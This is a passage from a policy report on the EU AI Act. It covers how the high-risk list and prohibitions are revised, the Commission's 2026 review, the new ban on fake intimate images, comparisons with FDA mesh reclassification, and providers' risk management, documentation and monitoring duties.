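However many complaints a type of software draws, it moves into the high-risk tier only if somebody changes the law's lists. The European Commission can amend Annex III and its exceptions by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period. Only new legislation can change the prohibited practices in Article 5.

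### Adding a use to Annex III

Under Article 7 of the AI Act, a new use can be added to the high-risk list in Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight areas the annex already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The Commission can add a system only if it falls within one of the eight areas, however strong the evidence of harm. Suppose researchers proved that chatbots giving advice on home repairs had caused a hundred fatal electric shocks. The Commission could not add these chatbots, because none of the areas covers home repairs. EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, asked the legislators to let the Commission update the areas as well. The MEP Kateřina Konečná proposed deleting the condition, according to Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, but the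 legislators kept it. The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, but only the legislators can add one.

The condition on risk requires a comparison with a listed use, but the Act does not specify which one. For example, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) compares the police uses already in Annex III with AI cameras that detect traffic offences or track crowd density. The Commission concluded that the cameras pose less risk, mainly because traffic offences are usually administrative and have milder consequences than crimes. The comparison had to be qualitative because nobody has a reliable rate of harm for the cameras or the listed police uses.

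The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 7, but the part of the Act that contains it now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Read literally, this prevents the Commission from adding a use before then, although a separate article has given it the power to do so since 1 August 2024. Adding a use earlier would have little effect anyway, because the high-risk duties do not apply until the same date.

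### How the original list came about

A new use has to match the risk of the existing high-risk uses, so it matters how those were chosen. The Commission chose most of them in the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal. The assessment identified recruitment, access to education, eligibility for social benefits and creditworthiness as high-risk, along with several uses in policing, the courts and migration.

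Its analysis starts from five characteristics of AI systems: opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. An opaque system, for example, makes it hard for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination. Because this reasoning does not depend on a count of past incidents, it suits harms that victims rarely notice.

In the assessment, the Commission also considered which uses of AI to prohibit. It cited China's social credit system, SyRI in the Netherlands and a scheme in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe as evidence for banning social scoring. It rejected a ban on exploitative targeting of voters and consumers because data protection law, consumer law and the planned Digital Services Act already dealt with much of the problem. More than 60 campaign groups had also asked for bans on predictive policing and on AI in benefits decisions and border control.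 The Commission rejected these because it thought safeguards could make such uses acceptable, and some of them beneficial.

The legislators later disagreed with part of this, and the final Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The boundary between high-risk and prohibited systems therefore changed between 2021 and 2024, before either set of rules had applied to anyone.

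### The criteria and the data for them

The Commission must consider eleven criteria when deciding whether a new use is risky enough. The Act gives them no weights. Incident databases have information on some of them.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Closest taxonomy field | Do incident databases supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Goal in GMF; purpose in VAIR | Partly: news reports describe actual use |
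| (b) Extent of use | None | No |
| (c) Type and amount of data processed | None | No |
| (d) Autonomy, and whether a person can override the system | Autonomy and safeguards in the Agent Incident Registry | Partly |
| (e) Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it | Harm events and issues in CSET; actual and potential harm in the AIAAIC-based taxonomy | Yes, with all the gaps in reporting |
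| (f) Potential extent of the harm | MIT's severity scores; affected groups in AIM | Partly: the number of victims is often missing |
| (g) Whether people depend on the outcome or can opt out | None | No |
| (h) Vulnerability and imbalance of power | Affected groups in AIM | Partly |
| (i) Whether the outcome is easy to correct | Repair actions in *What Comes After Harm?* | Partly: only what somebody tried |
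| (j) Benefits of the system | None | No |
| (k) Redress and prevention under existing EU law | None | No |

No incident database supplies the information needed for five of the eleven criteria for revising the tiers. Most of that information would have to come from providers, deployers or lawyers, and the Commission may need surveys to find out how widely people use a system.

Incident records matter most under criterion (e), which sets a low bar for evidence. According to Osborne Clarke, harm can be shown by "reports or documented allegations submitted to national competent authorities" or by other reports. An unproven complaint can therefore count, and a newspaper article probably can too. Significant concerns about the likelihood of harm are also enough, even if no harm has occurred. But the criterion is only one of eleven considerations, and even many allegations would not by themselves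 meet the condition on risk.

Tenant-screening software is a plausible candidate for addition to Annex III. Respondents to a 2025 Commission consultation complained that the annex does not clearly cover it. Suppose authorities received 40 documented allegations that such software wrongly rejected people with foreign names. The Commission would first have to accept that renting a home falls within the area of access to essential services. It could then compare the software with credit scoring, which Annex III already lists. The allegations would count under criterion (e), and the concentration of harm on one group would count under (f). In a city with few vacant flats, applicants have little power to refuse screening, and a flat let to someone else is hard to get back. These facts bear on (g), (h) and (i). For the remaining criteria, the Commission would need to know how many landlords use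 the software, what data it processes, and whether existing equality and data protection law already gives rejected tenants an effective remedy.

### Removing a use and changing the exceptions

The Commission can remove a use from Annex III if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. This test is stricter than the one for adding a use. A listed use could become safe enough that it would no longer qualify for addition, but stay on the list because it still posed some significant risk.

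A fall in recorded incidents would be poor evidence for removing a use from the high-risk tier. If incidents involving recruitment software became rare after 2027, the software might have become safe in itself, or the high-risk duties might be preventing the harm. Removing the duties would be reasonable only in the first case. One way to tell would be to compare providers that follow the duties with those whose older systems are exempt, if the two groups sell similar products to similar customers.

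A separate rule allows the Commission to add or modify exceptions in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems covered by Annex III pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete an exception where evidence of the same standard shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may reduce the overall level of protection.

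The Act does not define "concrete and reliable evidence". The phrase sets a higher standard than the "documented allegations" in Article 7, and a handful of press reports would probably not meet it. A single harmful product would not be enough either, because an authority can already reclassify a product whose provider wrongly claimed an exception. To delete the exception for preparatory tasks, the Commission would need to show that systems that qualify for it still do serious harm, perhaps because people seldom question the systems' preparatory work.

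Incident databases do not record whether a provider claimed an exception. The EU's register of exempted systems should record this, so analysts could look up the systems named in incident reports and count the cases for each exception. But the EU shortened the register's entries in 2026, and providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for claiming an exception. An analyst could find out which exception a provider relied on, but would have to ask an authority for the reasons.

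### The first yearly review

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III or the list of prohibited practices needs amending. The first assessment was late. *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the Commission had postponed it to deal with the rules on general-purpose models. The assessment appeared on 20 May 2026 and recommended no change to Annex III.

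The Commission gathered evidence from member states, a public consultation and an analysis of incidents. Most member states saw no reason to amend either list before the rules had been tried. The consultation received 547 responses, in which slightly over 10% of respondents proposed further bans and around 20% proposed additions to Annex III.

The consultation figures probably overstate satisfaction with the lists, because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as finding the list adequate. Someone who answered only the questions about medical devices would appear as a supporter of the current bans.

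For the incident analysis, the Commission sorted all 3,791 entries in the OECD's monitor from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 into six groups. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 10% concerned products covered by Annex I, mostly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others involved only missing labels on synthetic media, or hypothetical harm, and the Commission set those aside. That left around 30%, or roughly 1,100 entries, for closer study. Two thirds of these were relevant to the prohibitions, and one third fell within the areas of Annex III.

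In the Commission's figures, about 20% of all entries were relevant to the prohibitions and 10% to Annex III. MIT's tracker, by contrast, has about five times as many incidents in the high-risk tier as in the prohibited one. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because the Commission's 20% includes practices that merely resembled prohibited ones. Still, the two sources give very different pictures of which tier accounts for more harm.

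The European Commission acknowledges that the monitor's summaries were often too short to classify an event under the Act. For later steps, it uses phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of percentages, so nobody outside the Commission can check how many incidents led it to flag a particular use.

It flagged several uses for monitoring, including debt collection, tenant screening and political disinformation. It expressed less concern about AI for independent learning, partly because it found no incidents involving such systems. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, since news outlets are unlikely to report that a tutoring program steered a pupil towards easier material.

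The hardest case was chatbots that offer emotional support without claiming to be medical devices. The Commission found that most of them match no use in Annex III, and decided to gather more evidence before considering an amendment. Smith (2026) objects in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that these products have already caused documented deaths in Europe. But emotional support does not obviously belong to any of Annex III's eight areas, so the Commission probably could not add these chatbots under Article 7 even with stronger evidence.

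Article 112(11) also requires the Commission's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. The Commission published its approach in the May report, describing whom it consulted, which databases it read and which legal criteria it applied. The approach has no scale for comparing the risks of different uses, so two analysts could both follow it faithfully and still disagree about the risk of tenant screening.

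The next yearly assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission appears not to have published it by early December.

### The ban on fake intimate images

The two newest prohibitions, on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material, came from a process that overlapped with the review but did not depend on its completion.

The harm was well known by then. In 2023 the students in Almendralejo had made fake nude images of more than 20 girls. That October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images in one month on a single dark-web forum devoted to child abuse. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal in the United Kingdom.

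The practice became far more visible at the end of December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. These figures are broader than the new bans because the group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear and could not tell which images lacked consent. It is unknown how many of the 3 million images the bans would cover.

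The EU was already amending the AI Act at that point through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025. Members of the Parliament and national governments pushed to add a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission confirmed in a letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that the existing prohibitions did not cover them, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*.

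The Commission's May report explains this gap. The Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but only if the system distorted somebody's behaviour. An app that undresses a classmate in a photograph does not change how the classmate behaves. The Commission considers a new prohibition only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by the current list, and other EU laws leave a gap. It concluded that there was potentially such a gap here.

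The Commission reached a different conclusion about scams, which also appeared in many of the incidents. The existing ban on deceptive techniques may cover a system built for fraud if the financial harm is significant, so the Commission chose to see how national authorities interpret the requirement of significant harm.

Article 7 could not have closed the gap on intimate images. It applies only to Annex III, and high-risk status would still have let providers sell such apps if they met the documentation and testing duties. The legislators had to amend Article 5 themselves. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March (AI Law Wiki, *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May (digitalGOV, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, 2026), 13 days before the official review of the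 prohibitions came out.

Much of the speed was due to timing. According to the European Parliament, the legislators intended to adopt the amendments before the original start date of the high-risk rules. A ban attached to the amending bill could move much faster than a separate proposal. The bans have applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect.

The legal text is narrower than the public debate. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and only if the person is identifiable. It excludes an image of a colleague in a bikini, however humiliating, if no intimate parts are visible. It also excludes virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts, and edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture. The separate ban on child abuse material allows for police investigations and for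 testing whether a system complies.

According to the recitals, these limits keep the bans from disproportionately restricting freedom of expression and the freedom to do business. The recitals refer to "widespread use" and an "urgent need" but cite no incident counts. That may be enough for a prohibition, since the legislators were deciding whether anyone should be allowed to sell such a system at all, and knowing exactly how often harm occurred would hardly have changed their answer.

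The ban would probably not cover the students in Almendralejo. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a student who makes such images at home would be subject to criminal law instead. The Act would apply to the company that offered the app.

### Surgical mesh in the United States

Medical device regulators have long moved products to stricter categories after reports of harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. A manufacturer can usually sell a class II device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, whereas most class III devices need approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective.

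Surgical mesh was in class II. From 2002 the FDA cleared mesh products that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. In October 2008 the agency warned doctors that in three years it had received over 1,000 reports of complications from mesh used for prolapse and urinary incontinence, but it described the complications as rare.

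Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA received another 2,874 reports, of which 1,503 concerned prolapse repair. In July 2011 it announced that it no longer considered serious complications of transvaginal prolapse repair with mesh rare. In the published studies it had reviewed, mesh wore through the surrounding tissue in about 10% of women within a year of surgery.

By a rough calculation, the reports alone would have missed most of the harm. The FDA cited industry estimates implying about 75,000 transvaginal prolapse operations with mesh in 2010. If the number was similar in each of the three years, the 1,503 reports amount to about 0.7% of operations, roughly a fifteenth of the rate in the studies. The comparison is imprecise because the reports covered other complications too, and some concerned earlier operations.

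In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to carry out safety studies, and many stopped selling their products instead. In 2014 it proposed moving the mesh to class III, and it did so in January 2016. Manufacturers had until July 2018 to apply for approval. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the two companies still selling the mesh to stop, because they had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The reclassification applied only to transvaginal mesh for prolapse, and similar mesh for incontinence stayed in class II.

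The process took more than ten years from the first warning. It worked as well as it did because manufacturers had a legal duty to report, surgeons could recognise the injury, and the agency could estimate the number of operations. Few of the uses in Annex III have any of these advantages today. The order of events may be the most useful part of the example for AI regulators. The FDA first used the reports as a reason to look for better evidence, without trying to turn them into a rate, and then made the manufacturers produce some.

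### South Korea and India

Like the EU's law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists sensitive areas, such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Systems in these areas count as "high-impact" if they may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The government can add areas by presidential decree. In principle, it could therefore respond to harm from home-repair or emotional-support chatbots without going back to the legislature, which the European Commission cannot do. This flexibility leaves companies less certain about which products the law will cover in a few years.

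India has no legal tiers to revise. The guidelines that its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws. They recommend creating a national database of AI incidents and classifying risk using empirical evidence of harm in India. In the EU, by contrast, legislators wrote the list first and the Commission now looks for evidence about it. India's approach could avoid regulating harmless systems, but any classification based on its database would have the same gaps as the database.

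### Acting before or after the harm

One objection to all evidence-based revision is that it comes too late. By the time enough people have been harmed for a pattern to appear, the product may be widely used and its makers may have the money and customers to resist regulation. In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are still unknown. The 2021 impact assessment similarly notes that, if matters were left to the market, consumers might learn to avoid untrustworthy AI after enough incidents, but people would suffer in the meantime.

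The wording of the AI Act largely answers this objection. Article 7 lets the Commission consider potential harm and significant concerns, so it need not wait until someone is hurt. In practice, the Commission has been more cautious. In its first review, it excluded hypothetical incidents and cited a lack of empirical evidence as a reason for leaving several uses where they were.

That caution is defensible for emotion recognition in migration control. Such systems will be subject to high-risk duties from December 2027, and the Commission wants to see whether those duties are enough before it considers a ban. The argument is much weaker for emotional-support chatbots, most of which will not be subject to those duties. Their providers will generally not have to report serious incidents under the high-risk rules, so the Act will produce relatively little of the evidence the Commission is waiting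 for.

Others worry that vivid cases lead to bad laws. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a striking story can spread until the public greatly overestimates a danger and politicians feel they have to act. A scandal involving millions of sexualised images is the kind of event they had in mind. Tenant screening is unlikely to cause a similar reaction, even if it harms more people, because it produces no shocking images for rejected tenants to publish.

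The ban on fake intimate images fits this description only in part. The scandal probably explains why legislators acted in the spring of 2026 and not two years later. It does not explain everything they did, because the gap was real, and the Commission found it in incidents that all predated the scandal. The resulting text is also fairly narrow, with conditions on realism, consent and safeguards that a panicked legislature might have left out. A vivid case is more worrying for its effect on priorities, because less visible harms stay on a list for monitoring while legislators deal with the one in the headlines.

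The Commission could reduce both problems by stating in advance what evidence would trigger which response. A few credible allegations might lead to a request for data from providers, a confirmed pattern might lead to an independent study, and a high minimum rate of harm might lead to a proposal for new duties. The methodology under Article 112(11) would be a natural place to set out these steps, which would apply equally to a scandal and to a slow accumulation of complaints. However, the steps would not give the Commission new powers. Requiring providers of emotional-support chatbots to report serious incidents, for example, would probably take another amendment to the Act.

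## Risk management and technical documentation

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must document the risks and what it has done about them. At this stage there have been few or no incidents with its own product, so it has to rely on its own tests and on records of similar products. A harm taxonomy gives the provider a list of harms to consider and labels for finding comparable cases.

### The risk management cycle

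Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system, a process that the provider repeats throughout the AI system's life. The process has four steps in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke.

| Step | What the provider must do | What classified incidents can add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | List the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended | Harms that similar systems have already caused |
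| Estimate and evaluate | Judge the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse | Examples of misuse and of severe outcomes, but rarely a probability |
| Evaluate monitoring data | Look for further risks in data collected after release | Categories for comparing the provider's own complaints with outside records |
| Treat | Adopt measures against the identified risks | Likely causes, and safeguards that failed elsewhere |

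Article 9 covers "known" risks. It does not mention incident databases, but a provider would struggle to argue that a risk was unknown if a public database held a dozen cases of it.

The Act also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It must then control what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if a feasible design change would remove or reduce the risk. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable.

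A taxonomy will include some harms that Article 9 does not cover. The article applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which probably excludes a gradual loss of jobs among recruiters. It also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider might not have to list damage to property or the environment as such, although either can later make an event a serious incident.

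### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Authorities use it to check compliance, as do notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out outside assessments. Annex IV sets the minimum content under nine headings, which range from a general description of the system to the plan for monitoring it after release. Most information about harm belongs under three of them:

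- **Development (point 2):** test results, including tests for potentially discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports
- **Functioning and control (point 3):** accuracy for specific groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of risk
- **Risk management (point 5):** a detailed description of the Article 9 process

Annex IV does not prescribe harm categories. Two recruitment vendors could describe the same problem differently, one as "bias" and the other as "reduced accuracy for some users", and an authority comparing their files might not notice that the problem is the same. The authority could easily match the two entries if both vendors also gave the problem's code from a published taxonomy.

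Deployers receive a shorter document, the instructions for use. These must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The provider must also submit the instructions to the EU database of high-risk systems, except in areas such as policing and migration. Researchers could compare the instructions with incident reports but would not see the full risk analysis.

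### Exempt systems and public deployers

A provider that claims an exception under Article 6(3) has much less to document. It must record why the system is not high-risk, but Article 6(4) prescribes no form for this assessment and, unlike Article 11, does not expressly require updates. A careful provider would also note which complaints would undermine the exception, such as reports that recruiters rely on the order of the system's search results.

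Article 27 requires deployers that are public bodies, or private companies providing public services, to write their own assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The same applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Among the forty employers that use the invented ranking tool, a city council would have to write this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not.

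The council would describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, who will oversee the tool, and what will happen if the harm occurs. It must take account of the provider's instructions, so it could easily miss a harm that the provider overlooked. But the council may know things the provider does not, such as that half of its applicants are over 50. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

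### Simpler rules for smaller companies

The European Union's 2026 amendments reduced some of this paperwork. Small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), may now use the simplified technical documentation form that the Act already allowed for SMEs. The Commission must create the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

The Act also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for activities such as design, testing and record-keeping. Previously, only microenterprises could meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. The amendments extend this option to all SMEs that have no partner or linked companies. For small mid-caps, most fines are now capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

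Another change lets deployers of any size reuse or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment in their Article 27 assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire to help them.

Small companies must still follow the steps in Article 9. A start-up that sells a ranking tool may describe its risks more briefly than a large competitor, but it has to look for the same ones.

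### What developers write about their models

Developers already publish some information about risk in model cards, short documents that accompany an AI model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In July 2024, Hugging Face held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card.

A search for terms such as "bias", "limitations" and "misuse" found risk-related sections in 64,116 cards. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for information in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all those searched, described actual risks, and many of these descriptions were copied from other cards.

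Rao and colleagues kept the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections and used the language model GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase. Its extractions matched those of human annotators on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. After removing duplicates, partly by hand, they had a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

GPT-4o then sorted the risks into the seven domains of MIT's taxonomy. It classified each risk three times, and Rao and colleagues kept the categories that came up at least twice. The resulting categories matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. The researchers used the same procedure on the 869 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025. For the comparison, they counted all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, including copies.

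| MIT domain | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

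The largest omission was malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One card for a text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but Rao and colleagues consider this too vague to help prevent such fraud.

Researchers had different priorities. In MIT's collection of 967 risks from the research literature, 17% concerned malicious use, much closer to its share of incidents. Another 18% concerned socioeconomic and environmental harms, many of which develop too slowly to make the news.

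### From a model's risks to a system's risks

The table exaggerates the mismatch in some respects. A card normally mentions a risk once, however often the harm occurs. If every card named each of the seven domains once, each domain would get 14% of the mentions, and developers would seem to neglect discrimination. A few widely copied texts can also shift the developers' shares. The two sources cover different technology. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the AIID also contains cases about robots, self-driving cars and police facial recognition.

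Part of the gap would remain even with perfect data, because a model card describes a model, while an incident involves a deployed system. The developer of a text-ranking model can warn that it may reflect biases in its training data, but only a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model can add that applicants over 50 might get fewer interviews. The risk of fraud likewise depends on who uses a model and whom they target.

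The study is therefore weak evidence about how well providers will comply with the AI Act, since providers will be writing about systems with a stated purpose and under a legal duty. It does show that a provider who copied a model card into its technical documentation would give little attention to misuse, privacy and overreliance, although Article 9 explicitly covers foreseeable misuse. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk entry at least specify the situation in which the harm might occur.

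The Act requires companies to share some of this information with each other. Under the amended Article 25, if one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. For general-purpose models, Annex XII lists what the developer must tell companies that build on the model, such as the model's tasks, acceptable uses and training data. The list has no item for known harms, though Article 53 requires the documentation to explain the model's capabilities and limitations.

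### Documentation that software can compare

Shared terms would also let a provider's software regularly compare its documentation with the incident databases. AI Cards, a framework that Golpayegani and other researchers published in 2024, is one possible format for this documentation. Each card covers one intended use of a system, including its technical details, context and risk management, and has one version for people and one for software.

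For the ranking tool, a program could look up every incident with the purpose "ranking job applicants" and list the harm categories missing from the provider's file. The search might return complaints from disabled applicants when the file covers only age and sex. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether its own tool could cause the same harm.

Golpayegani and colleagues have also integrated their risk vocabularies, AIRO and VAIR, into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared set of terms for describing the use of personal data. A council could then use the same terms in both its data protection and Article 27 assessments.

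The main obstacle is with the incident databases. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, most risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, and MIT's is a spreadsheet. They single out the AI Vulnerability Database because its taxonomy comes with a defined data format. Until the larger incident databases adopt a similar format, someone has to translate their labels.

### What the standards require

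Standards could specify how much evidence from past incidents providers need, but so far they have done little to settle the question. ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, lists reports of incidents with similar systems among the sources organisations can use to identify risks. However, it is non-binding guidance, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

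The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing their own standard, prEN 18228. They sent the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May. Germany's public comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to a notice from the German standards body (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The text appears to have still been a draft in early December.

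StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a draft standard for identifying hazards, evaluating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and DIN notes that it is not meant for risks faced by organisations themselves. ISO/IEC 23894, by contrast, builds on a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so a company could follow it and give more weight to a possible lawsuit than to the harm to applicants its AI system rejects.

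The published scope of prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the acceptable level to them. It does not mention past incidents, and critics who want a mandatory search of incident records may have to wait for a later edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final vote after a positive consultation, in which case any comments will be addressed in the next version.

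The related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). But a company that follows the standard still has to work out for itself how to meet Article 9.

### A risk-register entry for the ranking tool

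Many companies record risks in a register, a table with one entry for each risk. The AI Act does not require one by name, but a register is a convenient way to document the steps in Article 9.

Suppose the ranking tool's provider is preparing the first release. The provider expects 200,000 applications a year, 50,000 of them from people over 50, and assumes that employers will interview the top tenth of each ranking. It tests the tool on 20,000 past applications, 5,000 of them from people over 50. Recruiters who could not see the applicants' ages had rated the two age groups equally suitable on average.

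| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model has learned from past hiring decisions and ranks older applicants below equally suitable younger ones |
| Affected group | Applicants over 50 |
| Harm category | Discrimination; opportunity loss (AIAAIC-based taxonomy) |
| Comparable incidents | iTutorGroup (age); Amazon (sex) |
| Severity | Moderate for one lost interview; serious for someone whom the tool ranks too low at many employers |
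| Likelihood before measures | 9% of older applicants reach the top tenth, when equal treatment would give 10% (95% range: 8.3% to 9.7%). About 500 lost interviews a year (150 to 850) |
| Measures | Remove graduation years and similar clues to age; retrain; repeat the test for each new version; tell employers how to check their own settings |
| Remaining risk | In the repeat test, 9.9% reach the top tenth (9.2% to 10.6%). Anything from no loss to about 400 lost interviews a year |

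The two comparable incidents are real. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that had learned from old CVs to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

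The iTutorGroup case involved the same harm as the register entry, age discrimination, but a fixed rule caused it. The Amazon case is more useful for choosing a risk management measure because its cause was much closer to the one in the entry, although the tool harmed a different group. A provider that searched only for age discrimination would have missed it. Neither case helps estimate how likely the harm is, and every number in the entry comes from the company's own test.

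Even those numbers are less certain than they look, because the ranges account only for chance in the selection of test applications. If all 20,000 came from three employers, the tool could behave quite differently at the other 37.

The company must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose it had set a threshold in advance, requiring at least 9.5% of older applicants to reach the top tenth. The estimate of 9.9% meets this threshold, but the low end of the range does not. The company could accept the result or test four times as many applications, which would roughly halve the width of the range. Article 9 leaves this choice largely to the provider, but equality law still applies, so a gap that the company considers acceptable could be illegal.

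Testing for other kinds of discrimination may be harder because EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin or disability. A provider may use such data to detect bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work.

### Taxonomies as checklists

Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets" when they assess risks. However, people given a list may stop looking for other risks when they reach the end of it, and harm taxonomies consist largely of harms people have already noticed. Before Jiao and colleagues added compulsive use and dependency, the provider of a companion chatbot could have worked through one of the older general taxonomies without considering either.

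Requiring a form also does not ensure that developers think about risks. The developers of nearly 53,000 models on Hugging Face had a template that asked about risks and left it unchanged.

But working without a list has problems too. The developers who described risks on Hugging Face mostly repeated the same few concerns, some as vague as "makes mistakes". Many had little reason to make an effort, so this is only weak evidence about companies with a legal duty. Still, it suggests that people can overlook whole types of harm even when no taxonomy has narrowed their attention.

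Providers can reduce the danger by adding an open category for harms not covered by the others and by consulting the people affected. The open category takes very little effort to add, but it will probably stay empty unless someone is responsible for filling it. Consultation is more likely to reveal something new. Older applicants might point out that an online form rejects applications without a graduation date, or that the tool seems to penalise years spent caring for a relative. A provider that had only ticked "discrimination" might have missed both problems.

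Consultation also has limits, since rejected applicants cannot see how the tool ranked them. Article 9 does not require it either. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but they can do so without consulting them. A recital merely suggests that deployers involve representatives of the affected groups in their Article 27 assessment.

A company should probably ask people openly what could go wrong before it shows them a taxonomy, because people who see the taxonomy first are likely to comment on the categories in front of them. The company can then use the taxonomy to look for anything that those people and its own staff have missed.

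## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

Before release, the ranking tool's provider tested it on 20,000 past applications. Employers will use it on ten times as many every year, with vacancies and settings that the provider never tested. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after the sale, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

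### The monitoring plan

Article 72, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the legal requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and law enforcement deployers need not hand over sensitive operational data.

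The employers who use the ranking tool hold much of the useful data. The provider's servers may record every ranking, but only the employers know who got an interview, how old the applicants were and who complained. The provider would be wise to write access to this data into its contracts, as far as data protection law allows. It could also regularly search the public databases for incidents with similar tools.

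As part of risk management, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data. If older applicants lose more interviews than the company estimated, it has to correct the entry in its risk register and consider new measures.

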